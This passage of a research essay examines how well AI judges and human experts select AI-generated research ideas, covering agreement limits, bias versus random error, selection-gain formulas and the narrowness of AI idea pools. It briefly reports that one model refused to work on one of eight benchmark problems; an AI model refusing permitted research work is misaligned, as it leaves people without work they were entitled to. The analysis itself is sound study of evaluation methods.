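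Some pairs are also much easier to judge than others. The systems in Ideation Arena ranged from GPT-5.1, with a chess-style rating of 1,294, to an agent based on GPT-4o, with 675. With a gap that large, the stronger system should win about 97% of the time. The weaker systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a full proposal, and a judge needs little scientific taste to notice that. In LigBench, the pairs that GPT-5 got wrong on overall rating differed by an average of only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. A ranker that sorts 200 proposals from one model has to compare many close pairs and few easy ones.

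A judge's score depends just as much on the reference standard. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after accounting for how they rated each hypothesis's quality. A judge could therefore lose points in that study for failing to predict a scientist's personal preferences. Even a judge that matched reviewers perfectly might be poor at predicting which experiments will work.

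#### How disagreement between experts limits the score

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, which sounds paradoxical. Suppose that for every pair of ideas, 70% of experts prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two random experts then agree with a probability of

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If experts split 70–30 between two ideas, two random experts agree 58% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random expert 70% of the time, and no model can do better. *The Alien Space of Science* reports nearly the same numbers, with experts agreeing with each other 58% of the time and GPT-5.5 agreeing with them 68% of the time. So 68% may be close to the best possible score on that test, even though it sounds mediocre.

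The same calculation for Ideation Arena gives a limit of about 68%, yet the best judge scored 72.56%, probably because the two figures cover different sets of votes. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between experts only on the 3,888 pairs that at least two experts had judged, and those pairs may have been harder. Similarly, the 61.0% that Bao and colleagues use as a human benchmark is only a rough guide, because it comes from reviewers of conference papers, who were not rating AI hypotheses about their own work.

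### Random error and shared bias

Agreement rates also don't distinguish a judge's random mistakes from its systematic ones. A random mistake is one where the model would answer differently if the proposals appeared in the other order, while a systematic mistake, or bias, recurs however often the model is asked. A ranker can average out random mistakes by making more comparisons, but this doesn't reduce bias.

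A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a judge's score for an idea is its true quality, plus a bias towards some irrelevant feature such as length, plus random error. If the three are unrelated, the average of *n* such scores correlates with true quality at

ρ = 1 / √(1 + *b* + *e*/*n*)

where *b* is the variance due to bias and *e* is the variance due to random error in one score, both relative to the variance in true quality. With *e* = 2, the ranker validity ρ changes like this:

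| Scores averaged | No bias (*b* = 0) | Bias as large as quality (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

With one score per idea, the two judges look similar. With a hundred scores per idea, the unbiased judge is nearly perfect, while the biased judge has stopped improving. The biased judge has also become very consistent, which someone could easily mistake for accuracy. Si and colleagues gave a similar warning that AI reviewers "may be trading variance for bias".

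In a rerun with 500 comparisons from Ideation Arena, GPT-4o gave consistent answers only 45.0% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Ten newer judges were consistent between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time. A simple remedy is to ask in both orders, as Artiles and colleagues did in their Swiss-style tournament of research reports.

Length is a plausible source of bias. When two systems in Ideation Arena had similar ratings, the model judges picked the longer proposal as better overall in 58.9% of their decisive choices, and the experts did so in 55.8% of pairs. The gap was wider on novelty, where the models chose the longer proposal 58.8% of the time and the experts 52.8%. A longer proposal may contain more useful detail, so some of this preference may be justified. But if people and models both give too much credit for length, they will agree more often without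 judging the science any better.

Nothing suggests that length drove the 2024 ranker's choices, since its picks were about as long as those Si chose. A more worrying possibility is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been judging its own writing. Bao and colleagues argue that models that generate ideas and models that judge them learn from much the same text, so their agreement reflects shared assumptions more than shared standards. A model that tends to write a certain kind of idea may also tend to approve it. Fluent wording could also sway the ranker, and rewriting every proposal in one style removes only part of that effect.

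Judges' scores also bunch together. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the three judges rated most hypotheses in the upper middle of the nine-point scale and rarely used the extremes. Explicitly encouraging them to give extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. A judge that scores this way can't separate good ideas from very good ones, even if it doesn't favour the wrong ones. Asking it to choose between two ideas avoids this problem, which supports the decision to build the 2024 ranker on pairs.

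What Si's reranking measured depends on whether the automatic ranker's errors came mostly from randomness or from bias. If they were mostly random, several hundred more comparisons per topic might have closed much of the gap without any human help. If they were mostly bias, the ranker would have kept passing over the same good ideas, and only a different judge could have found them. Rerunning the tournament several times with new random pairings in the first round would be a simple way to check. If the top 49 changed a lot between runs, random error would probably be the main problem. If the same ideas kept winning and expert reviewers still ranked them no higher than the rest, the problem would be bias.

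## How well human experts select ideas

A human-selected set can show how good an AI system's ideas could look under better ranking only if the person selects better than any machine the researchers could have used. Si and colleagues knew that their automatic ranker made mistakes, but they did not measure how many Si made when selecting ideas. Other studies give some idea of how reliable an expert is likely to be at this task.

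### How often experts agree

When experts disagree about which ideas are good, one expert will often choose ideas that the others would not have chosen. To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used the first half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all the ideas, then checked how often the second half agreed. They averaged the results over 20 random splits. Reviewers who scored at random would agree 50% of the time.

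The reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a reviewer consistency experiment at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for the ICLR 2024 submissions about language models. Conference reviewers also see experimental results, and papers usually have more reviewers than the two to four who judged each idea. Averaging more reviews raises agreement.

These percentages can give a rough estimate of ranker validity, ρ. If two halves "agree" when they put an idea on the same side of the median, and scores follow a bell curve, then each percentage corresponds to a correlation *r* between the halves. If a shared sense of quality is all the halves have in common, ρ is the square root of *r*.

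| Reviewers | What they judged | Agreement | *r* | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Proposals | 56.1% | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Full papers | 66.0% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| ICLR 2024 | Full papers | 71.9% | 0.42 | 0.65 |

In this model, a selector's gain is ρ times the gain from perfect selection. If perfect selection would raise the average score by two points, a selector with a ρ of 0.35 would raise it by 0.7. Perfect selection here means choosing the ideas that experts rate highest on average, which may not be the ideas that work best.

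The true figure for Si's task could well be higher than 0.35, because the reviewers saw few of the weakest AI ideas, and experts probably agree more about bad ideas than about how to rank decent ones. Still, other studies of proposals also find low agreement. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people who chose the better of two research proposals had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

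Adding more selectors should help. With *k* independent judges of this kind, the validity of their average score is

ρ = √(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

If the correlation between individual judges' ratings is *r* = 0.12, five judges' combined ratings would have a validity of 0.64, nearly double that of one judge. They would improve on one judge this way only if the judges make different mistakes.

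### When experts make the same mistakes

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that experts predicted the outcomes of A/B tests about as well as chance. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to different users and compares the results. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests predicted the outcomes of 50 of them and were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, and even their high-confidence answers were right only 49.3% of the time.

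Yet the practitioners agreed with each other at a rate well above chance, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They seem to have learned the same rules of thumb, which didn't work on these tests. When the scores of *n* judges correlate at *r*, the group is only as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Here *r* was 0.54, so fifteen experts were about as informative as 1.8 independent judges.

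A/B tests are very different from NLP research, but the example shows that agreement alone can't establish that a person selects ideas well. To find out whether experts can recognise ideas that work, researchers have to compare the experts' predictions with experimental results.

### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. Each question described a research goal and two methods, for example two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which method would do better on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores.

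The researchers took the methods and results from published conference papers. They paired methods only within the same paper, because differences in experimental set-up can make results from separate papers hard to compare. The winner of each pair was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. The dataset had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024.

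Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the 6,000 pairs and their correct answers. They also gave it a search tool that found and summarised earlier papers. The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better, even with the search tool.

For the human comparison, 25 NLP researchers judged 45 of the test pairs. The pairs covered five NLP topics, with five researchers for each topic, and 68% of the researchers had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair.

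| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, so the 60.0% isn't evidence that some experts are good at selecting ideas. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

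The experts didn't agree much either. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority answer 75.1% of the time. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

Experts were often misled by complexity when the more mathematical of two ideas was the one that failed, while the fine-tuned system was not. This weakness is worrying in someone who selects from written proposals, because a proposal can look sophisticated without any experiment to support it.

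#### How far the result goes

The system judged seven more of the 45 pairs correctly than the experts' majority vote did. A simple significance test gives p ≈ 0.13, so the true gap may be smaller than the measured one. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be between about 35% and 63%.

The scoring was stricter for the models than for the people. Wen and colleagues asked each model about every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%, so the untuned models were not necessarily guessing, although they were far less useful than the fine-tuned one.

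Taking both ideas from the same paper could also let a model pick winners by recognising the authors' own method, without learning anything about what works. Authors usually compare their new method with older ones, and they rarely publish a method that loses. Wen and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested for 289 other possible shortcuts that a language model had suggested, and most had little effect. But they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out shortcuts entirely.

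A stronger test used unpublished ideas from the follow-up to the 2024 study, in which researchers carried out some of the human and AI proposals. The system had to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve. It was right for 21 of 33 ideas (63.6%). The answers could not have come from a published paper, but the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes chance. The paper also gives no accuracy for a simple rule, such as always predicting that the baseline wins. Selecting ideas is also a different task, because it requires choosing between two ideas that nobody has tried.

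### Smaller models and newer ones

A small model can rank ideas well after training. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list how different methods score on the same benchmark, so the two ideas in a pair could come from different papers. They used the same strict scoring, in which random guessing gives 25%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.1% of the test pairs right before training and 77.1% afterwards, while GPT-5 got 61.1%.

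The trained model was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest results and about 85% of the others. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scored 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 77%, but the small model had no search tool and had not been trained on that kind of data.

Outside NLP, on topics such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no version reached 50%, and neither did GPT-5. A ranker trained on one field may therefore lose much of its advantage in another. Mule and colleagues did not test human experts or use their model to choose from a pool of AI-generated ideas.

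Newer general-purpose models can predict results fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five such models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect a machine learning program's score. The models predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 69% to 82% of the changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made predictions that correlated with the results at 0.70. By the same bell-curve reasoning as above, its top choice would achieve about 70% of the gain from perfect selection.

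The task in the study was probably easier than ranking research proposals. The models had the code for each change, and half of the ideas were deliberate attempts to make the score worse, whereas every idea in a real pool is meant to help. Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models' predictions were more optimistic for their own ideas, which makes it a little less likely that the 2024 ranker favoured Claude's proposals because Claude had written them.

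*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did compare new models with people. It gave 24 experts and 20 models the same kind of task, choosing one experiment after another to solve a machine learning problem. A separate coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. On the other seven, it used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

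This is the best evidence that a machine can now beat experts at choosing what to try, but both sides could learn from each result before choosing again, which someone picking from a pool of proposals can't do. Models still seem to struggle to rank their own proposals. In Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. A panel of three AI models later judged which experiment had been the most valuable. The agents' first choices matched the panel's more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than taking the experiment the agent had written first.

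### How people choose from a brainstorm

Psychologists found weaknesses in how people select ideas long before anyone used AI to generate them. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared groups that brainstormed together with "nominal" groups, whose members worked alone and then pooled their ideas. Every group also selected its best ideas, half of them after they had finished generating ideas and half while they were still generating them.

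The nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, but they didn't select better ones. Neither kind of group chose better than chance. The ideas they selected were on average no better than the ones they rejected, so the selection gain was close to zero. *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (2014), by the same researchers, describes a wider pattern in which groups with more ideas tend to have more good ones, but the number of ideas is unrelated to the quality of those they select.

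One reason is that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, as Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) report in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, an overview of their research. This preference is sensible for someone who has to carry out the idea, but it works against anyone looking for the most creative ideas in a large pool.

Si doesn't seem to have had this bias. His picks scored slightly higher than the ranker's on novelty and excitement as well as on feasibility. He was also in a different situation, as an expert choosing from a machine's ideas, with no attachment to any of them and a clear reason to look for the most impressive. The brainstorming results therefore show that people can fail to find the good ideas in a pool, but not that Si's choices were no better than chance.

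### What a human selector does well

An expert can check whether someone has already published an idea. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal wasn't new. A model can also search the literature, but the 2024 ranker compared only the text of two proposals, so it couldn't detect when both had been done before.

Experts also notice steps that wouldn't work. One reviewer pointed out that an AI proposal involved training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which would need a lot of expensive hardware. Others found proposals that used unsuitable datasets or didn't explain how to carry out a crucial step. Models can be much too lenient about such problems. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same proposals. With a standard prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B caught only 5.4% of the proposals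 that the experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

In the 2024 study, however, reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. A selector who threw out every impractical idea would therefore hardly have raised the pool's average overall score, though the pool would have been better for anyone planning to run the experiments.

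Experts can also judge well which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts and models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts were right about 20% of the time and models 14% to 26% of the time. Both also rated how predictable each result was. Experts' accuracy ranged from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the result.

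This could be a major advantage for someone picking only 49 ideas out of 1,400. They don't need to judge every proposal accurately, as long as they can find a few that they are right to be sure about. But the A/B test practitioners lacked this ability, and it isn't clear which group NLP researchers resemble when they read proposals.

Finally, a selector from the same field shares many of the reviewers' standards. Two small studies give an idea of how well researchers can anticipate each other's judgement:

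- In *SciΠvot* (2026), 13 PhD students and postdocs read the records of research projects and chose between two plans for each. They picked the plan that matched a senior researcher's correction in 73.4% of 248 cases, with an AI assistant available to explain the records.
- Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked ten people to guess which of two next steps a paper's authors had recommended. More precisely, the participants chose the direction they thought the project should take, and 61.1% of their choices matched the authors'.

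Sharing the reviewers' standards helps a selector most when the outcome is a review score, as it was in the 2024 study. It helps less with predicting experimental results, because the selector and the reviewers may be impressed by the same flawed ideas.

A more senior selector would not necessarily do better. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), which covers predictions about social science data, professors did about as well as PhD students at predicting which factors would matter individually, and specialists in the topic did about as well as non-specialists. Specialists did better at one harder task, predicting how factors related to gender inequality would combine.

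### Choosing between a person and a trained ranker

A person is probably better than a model at picking ideas that expert reviewers will like in a field with few past ratings to train on. People can look up earlier work and judge an unfamiliar kind of proposal without thousands of examples. That advantage shrinks as ratings accumulate. In biology and social science, the judge model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings already agreed with such ratings slightly more often than conference reviewers agree with each other.

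A trained ranker seems better than human experts at finding ideas that will work, provided that the field has plenty of published results and the new ideas resemble the old ones. The evidence is strongest in NLP, but even there the direct comparison with experts rests on 45 pairs. The training data also determines which ideas the ranker ranks highly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on citations, which would be good for finding ideas that other researchers will cite, but not necessarily ones that beat a baseline.

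The size of the pool matters too. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent about 32 minutes on each idea. At that pace, one person would need nearly 750 hours to read 1,400 proposals, so a single selector has to skim. A ranker could cut the pool to the top fifth, which a person could read carefully in about 150 hours. But that person would never see the good ideas the ranker had wrongly discarded, and Si's reranking was meant to correct that mistake.

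In 2024, Si may well have been the best selector available. The automatic ranker was close to chance on the study's own ideas, and when Wen and colleagues later fine-tuned the older model GPT-3.5-turbo to predict results, it reached only 53.7% accuracy. Researchers who repeat the design today can't assume that a person is best. They could check by having the person and a trained ranker select from the same set of ideas, whose review scores or experimental results are already known, and comparing their picks before either selects from the new pool.

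## What the human-selected score does and does not bound

Si wanted his selection to estimate an upper bound on the quality of the AI's ideas. But if he missed some good ideas, the score of the ones he picked is only a lower bound on the quality of the pool. The score can also be an upper bound on what the automated system would achieve with a better ranker, though only under conditions that may no longer hold. A simple model of selection makes the two bounds easier to distinguish.

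### The selection-gain formula

Suppose the true qualities of the ideas in a pool follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation σ. A selector scores every idea and keeps those with the highest scores. Rescale the scores so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, which leaves their order unchanged. If quality and score are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud), then for any idea

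quality = *m* + σ × (ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise)

The noise is everything about an idea's quality that the score misses. It averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the score. The selection gain then follows in three steps:

1. The selector sees only the score, so the ideas it keeps have average noise, and the noise term drops out.
2. Call the average score of the kept ideas *i*, the selection intensity. The average quality of those ideas is *m* + σ × ρ × *i*.
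3. Subtracting the pool average *m* leaves

selection gain = ρ × *i* × σ

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this for a selector that keeps only its top candidate. Its simulations agreed with the formula to within 0.011σ.

Plant and animal breeders have long used the same equation to predict how much the next generation will improve if they breed only from the best. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* defines a breeder's accuracy as the correlation between estimated and true breeding value, which is equivalent to ranker validity.

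The value of *i* depends only on the fraction kept. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, another work on breeding, calculates *i* by dividing the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off by the fraction kept. Keeping 7 of 200 ideas (3.5%) puts the cut-off 1.81 standard deviations above the average, where the curve's height is 0.077, so *i* is 0.077 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 2.2. Keeping half of the pool would give an *i* of 0.8, and keeping the single best idea would give about 2.7.

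#### From accuracy to validity

Studies more often report how often a selector picks the better of two ideas. For two ideas drawn at random from the pool, the same model gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The selector is right when the difference between the two ideas' scores has the same sign as the difference between their qualities. Each possible pair of ideas can be represented as a point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates the pairs where the first idea has the higher score from those where the second does, and another line does the same for quality. The lines meet at an angle θ whose cosine is ρ. The selector is wrong only in the two wedges between the lines, which contain θ/π of all directions, so its accuracy is 1 − θ/π, which is equivalent to the formula above.

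*CL*, a statistics handout from East Carolina University, attributes the formula to a 1994 article by Dunlap, who applied it to the heights of fathers and sons. Those heights correlate at 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

#### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Si needed an average of seven ideas per topic from about 200, so *i* is about 2.2.

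| Accuracy on random pairs | Validity (ρ) | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 55% (a weak ranker) | 0.16 | 0.34σ |
| 60% (a somewhat better person) | 0.31 | 0.68σ |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.29σ |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.78σ |
| 100% (perfect selection) | 1 | 2.2σ |

The person is only five points more accurate than the ranker but gains twice as much, because the gain depends on how far accuracy is above 50%. The person still achieves less than a third of the possible gain.

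The ranker accuracies that Si and colleagues measured don't belong in this table, because both of their tests were easier than choosing between two random ideas from one pool.

#### Where the model fails

ρ describes how well a selector does across the whole pool, but only its favourites count. Reddy M and Karmakar found large errors in both directions. In one test with short computer programs, a judge with a validity of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of what a perfect judge would have, because some bad programs had features that it rated very highly. Real language models judging code did the reverse. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the truth, yet they achieved 0.74 of the perfect result when choosing from 32 candidates, since they were good at recognising the best ones. Using the correlation between ranks, along with the actual spread of quality, brought the typical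 error down to about 4%.

The breeding paper *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* traces the equation to the statistician Cochran and notes that it strictly applies only to a single population in which the selector is equally accurate throughout. The 2024 study had seven topics, and Si may have judged ideas much more accurately on some than on others.

The formula predicts a particular selector's score poorly, but it still helps show what a score can and can't establish, because most of those conclusions require only that no selector can do better than a perfect one.

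### A lower bound on the best ideas in the pool

Si could pick only from the ideas in the pool, so the true quality of his 49 picks is at most that of the best 49 he could have picked with the same number per topic. The gap between the two is unknown, and the 0.49-point lead over the ranker doesn't help much in estimating it.

Suppose that σ is one point on the review scale. Dividing 0.49 by *i* gives 0.22, so Si's validity would be 0.22 higher than the ranker's. That leaves a wide range of possibilities:

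| Ranker's ρ | Si's ρ | Si's gain over the pool average | Further gain from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |

The lower bound is very loose in the first case, where the pool holds far better ideas than the ones selected, and nearly tight in the second. Something like the first case seems more likely because experts agree so little about proposals, but the scores alone are consistent with both.

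Trying to get a tighter bound by treating the ideas with the highest review scores as the result of perfect selection would exaggerate how good the pool's best ideas are. Reviewers make mistakes, and an idea with a very high score has usually had some luck. In the model, an idea whose average review is two standard deviations above the mean is only 2ρ standard deviations above it in quality, which would be 0.7 if the reviewers' validity were 0.35.

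### An upper bound on the automated system, for now

If the machine is a worse judge than the person it replaces, the human-selected score is an upper bound on what the automated system could achieve by selecting the same number of ideas from the same pool. Si and colleagues probably assumed the machine was a worse judge, which was reasonable in 2024.

The human-selected score is no longer an upper bound once someone builds a better ranker than the person. In the worked example, a ranker that is right 70% of the time gains 1.29σ, almost twice as much as the person, who is right 60% of the time. Trained rankers already seem to beat experts at predicting which NLP methods will work, so a system that uses one could score higher than a set that a person picked.

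Selection by two people could also exceed the bound, so the one-person score isn't a ceiling even on human selection. If two people are each right 60% of the time and their scores are related only because both partly track quality, averaging their scores raises the validity from 0.31 to 0.42 and the gain from 0.68σ to 0.92σ.

The human-selected score is more accurately described as an estimate of how the system would perform with a ranker as good as Si. Readers can treat it as an upper bound if they expect automatic rankers to match Si but not surpass him. Readers who think rankers will surpass him would also expect the system to exceed this score.

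### A different model or prompt makes a different pool

Both bounds apply to a single pool, which one model generated from one set of instructions. A better generator could raise the pool's average *m*, widen its spread σ or add more distinct ideas. Raising *m* by 0.68σ, with no selection, would help as much as the 60% person does.

Small changes in the instructions can change the pool substantially. Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 research directions, each combining three items from a fixed list of 273. The model returned 190 distinct combinations when they made 300 separate requests and 277 when they asked for all 300 at once.

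*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind, with more than 90,000 proposals from six models under four set-ups. In the simplest, the model was given only the role of a researcher in a certain field. In another, it was given a topic and access to proposals that other copies had written in an earlier round. For research on automated science with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, switching from the first of these set-ups to the second increased the number of distinct pairings of task and method from 710 to 3,441. A set of human papers equal in number to the proposals had 2,871.

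Yet the more varied pool was hardly any closer to the research people went on to do. Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026, after the models' library of papers ended. Across all models, fields and set-ups, the proposals matched the human papers' ideas at only about 18% of the level at which human papers matched each other's. The models often identified the same problems as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same approaches. Expert reviewers expected the proposals without a human counterpart to be the least likely to succeed, though lacking a counterpart isn't necessarily a fault, since a good idea may be one that nobody else has had.

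A weak human-selected score is therefore poor evidence that AI systems can't produce good ideas, since the score may be low only because the researchers used an old model or a bad prompt. A strong score doesn't have this problem, because the system tested did produce good ideas.

### How duplicates limit every selector

Si and colleagues kept only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 short ideas per topic, because the rest were near-duplicates. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the agent kept generating, so running it for longer would have added few new ones.

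By the formula, keeping 7 of 4,000 distinct ideas instead of 7 of 200 would raise *i* from 2.2 to about 3.2, provided the extra ideas were as good and as varied as the first 200.

| Selector | Gain with 200 ideas | Gain with 4,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 55% ranker | 0.34σ | 0.50σ |
| 60% person | 0.68σ | 0.99σ |
| Perfect selection | 2.2σ | 3.2σ |

For the weak ranker, having twenty times as many ideas adds only 0.16σ, while raising its accuracy from 55% to 60% adds 0.34σ with the original 200. A selector that can barely tell good ideas from bad gains little from having more of them. The duplicates mattered most for the best ideas that nobody found.

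The number of ideas a selector needs grows extremely quickly as its validity falls. A perfect selector that picks the best of 10 ideas gains 1.54σ. By the exact calculation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a selector with a validity of 0.5 needs about 570 ideas to gain as much, and the 60% person, with a validity of 0.31, needs about 1.8 million. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a shortcut, *N* to the power 1/ρ², but warn that it greatly overstates the number needed for pools of practical size. For a validity of 0.5, it gives 10,000 instead of 570.

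#### Were there really only 200?

The true number of distinct ideas may have been higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined a well-known claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. The study behind that claim, like Si and colleagues, counted two texts as alike when their measured similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded that threshold even though the answers expressed different ideas. Answers to the same prompt share a subject and vocabulary, which is enough to raise their measured similarity. After allowing for this, they still found some real similarity between answers.

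Si and colleagues used their own similarity measure and chose the threshold after inspecting pairs of ideas by hand, so the error rate in their study could be much lower. But they compared each new idea with every earlier one, so the chance of a false match grew with the pool. If the measure wrongly matched just 1% of pairs of different ideas, and those errors were independent, an idea that differed from all 200 earlier ones would have a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of being kept. Once the pool reached that size, the rule would discard most new ideas even if the agent had not run out of them.

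The rule also keeps the earlier of two similar ideas, even if the later one is better. A person who reads only the remaining ideas can't correct either mistake.

### How narrow AI idea pools are

Several studies from 2026 support the view that AI pools are narrower than they look. In the largest, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, starting each run from five published papers. Breadth, measured as the average distance in meaning between two ideas in the same area, was 7.5% lower for the AI ideas (0.554) than for human papers (0.599). The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those starting papers.

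The 7.5% gap is modest but consistent. The AI ideas fell short of the human papers with all five designs, with all five models, and in 11 of the 12 broad fields, with mathematics the exception. The gap also doesn't seem to be limited to small models, since GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the test, produced the least varied ideas of all.

Combining models makes a set of ideas only slightly more varied. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares hypotheses that different models wrote after reading the same paper. Their average similarity was 0.64 for one set of papers and 0.70 for another, compared with 0.39 and 0.30 for hypotheses about different papers. For every paper, taking one hypothesis from each of ten models gave more variety than taking ten from a single model, but the difference was small.

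AI-generated ideas also tend to be similar in kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted 11,683 ideas from published papers by the reason for doing the research, and did the same for ideas that nine models wrote from the same background literature. Connecting separate strands of work was the reason for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. A pool of 200 AI ideas may therefore contain few proposals to measure something new or explain a puzzling failure.

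None of these studies measured σ, the spread of *quality*. Ideas can be close in meaning and still differ greatly in how well they would work. For example, one small change to a prompt may help a lot while another does nothing. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) comes closer because it has an objective score. Its AI agents read financial reports, then spent several rounds proposing signals for predicting returns and keeping the ones that tested well. The final set tended to score higher when an agent's candidates within a round were less alike (rank correlation between similarity and score = −0.43, p = 0.024).

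That result covers only 28 runs by four models, though. The two GPT models had the most varied candidates and the fullest final sets, so they may have been better at the whole task. The result makes it more plausible, but not certain, that narrow pools lead to worse outcomes.

Changing how a model generates ideas can reduce crowding, as Azad and Baten (2026) found in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* and as the batch requests and shared proposals above also suggest. A person who reranks one narrow pool can't select the ideas that a better procedure would have added.

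### When selectors and reviewers share the same taste

So far, we have modeled review scores as if they measured quality. But reviewers may also like a proposal for its fashionable terms, impressive mathematics or tidy plan. If the selector likes the same things, the selected ideas will score higher without being any better.

The formula can include this. Suppose that a review score is the sum of an idea's quality, with spread σ_Q, and its surface appeal, with spread σ_T, and that the two are unrelated. Let the selector's scores have a correlation of ρ_Q with quality and ρ_T with surface appeal. Each part then follows the same steps as before:

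gain in review score = (*i* × ρ_Q × σ_Q) + (*i* × ρ_T × σ_T)

The first term is the quality part and the second is the taste part. Here are three imaginary selectors who each keep 7 of 200 ideas, with both spreads set to one point:

| Selector | ρ_Q | ρ_T | Quality part | Taste part | Gain in review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores surface appeal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Responds to both equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
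| Easily impressed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

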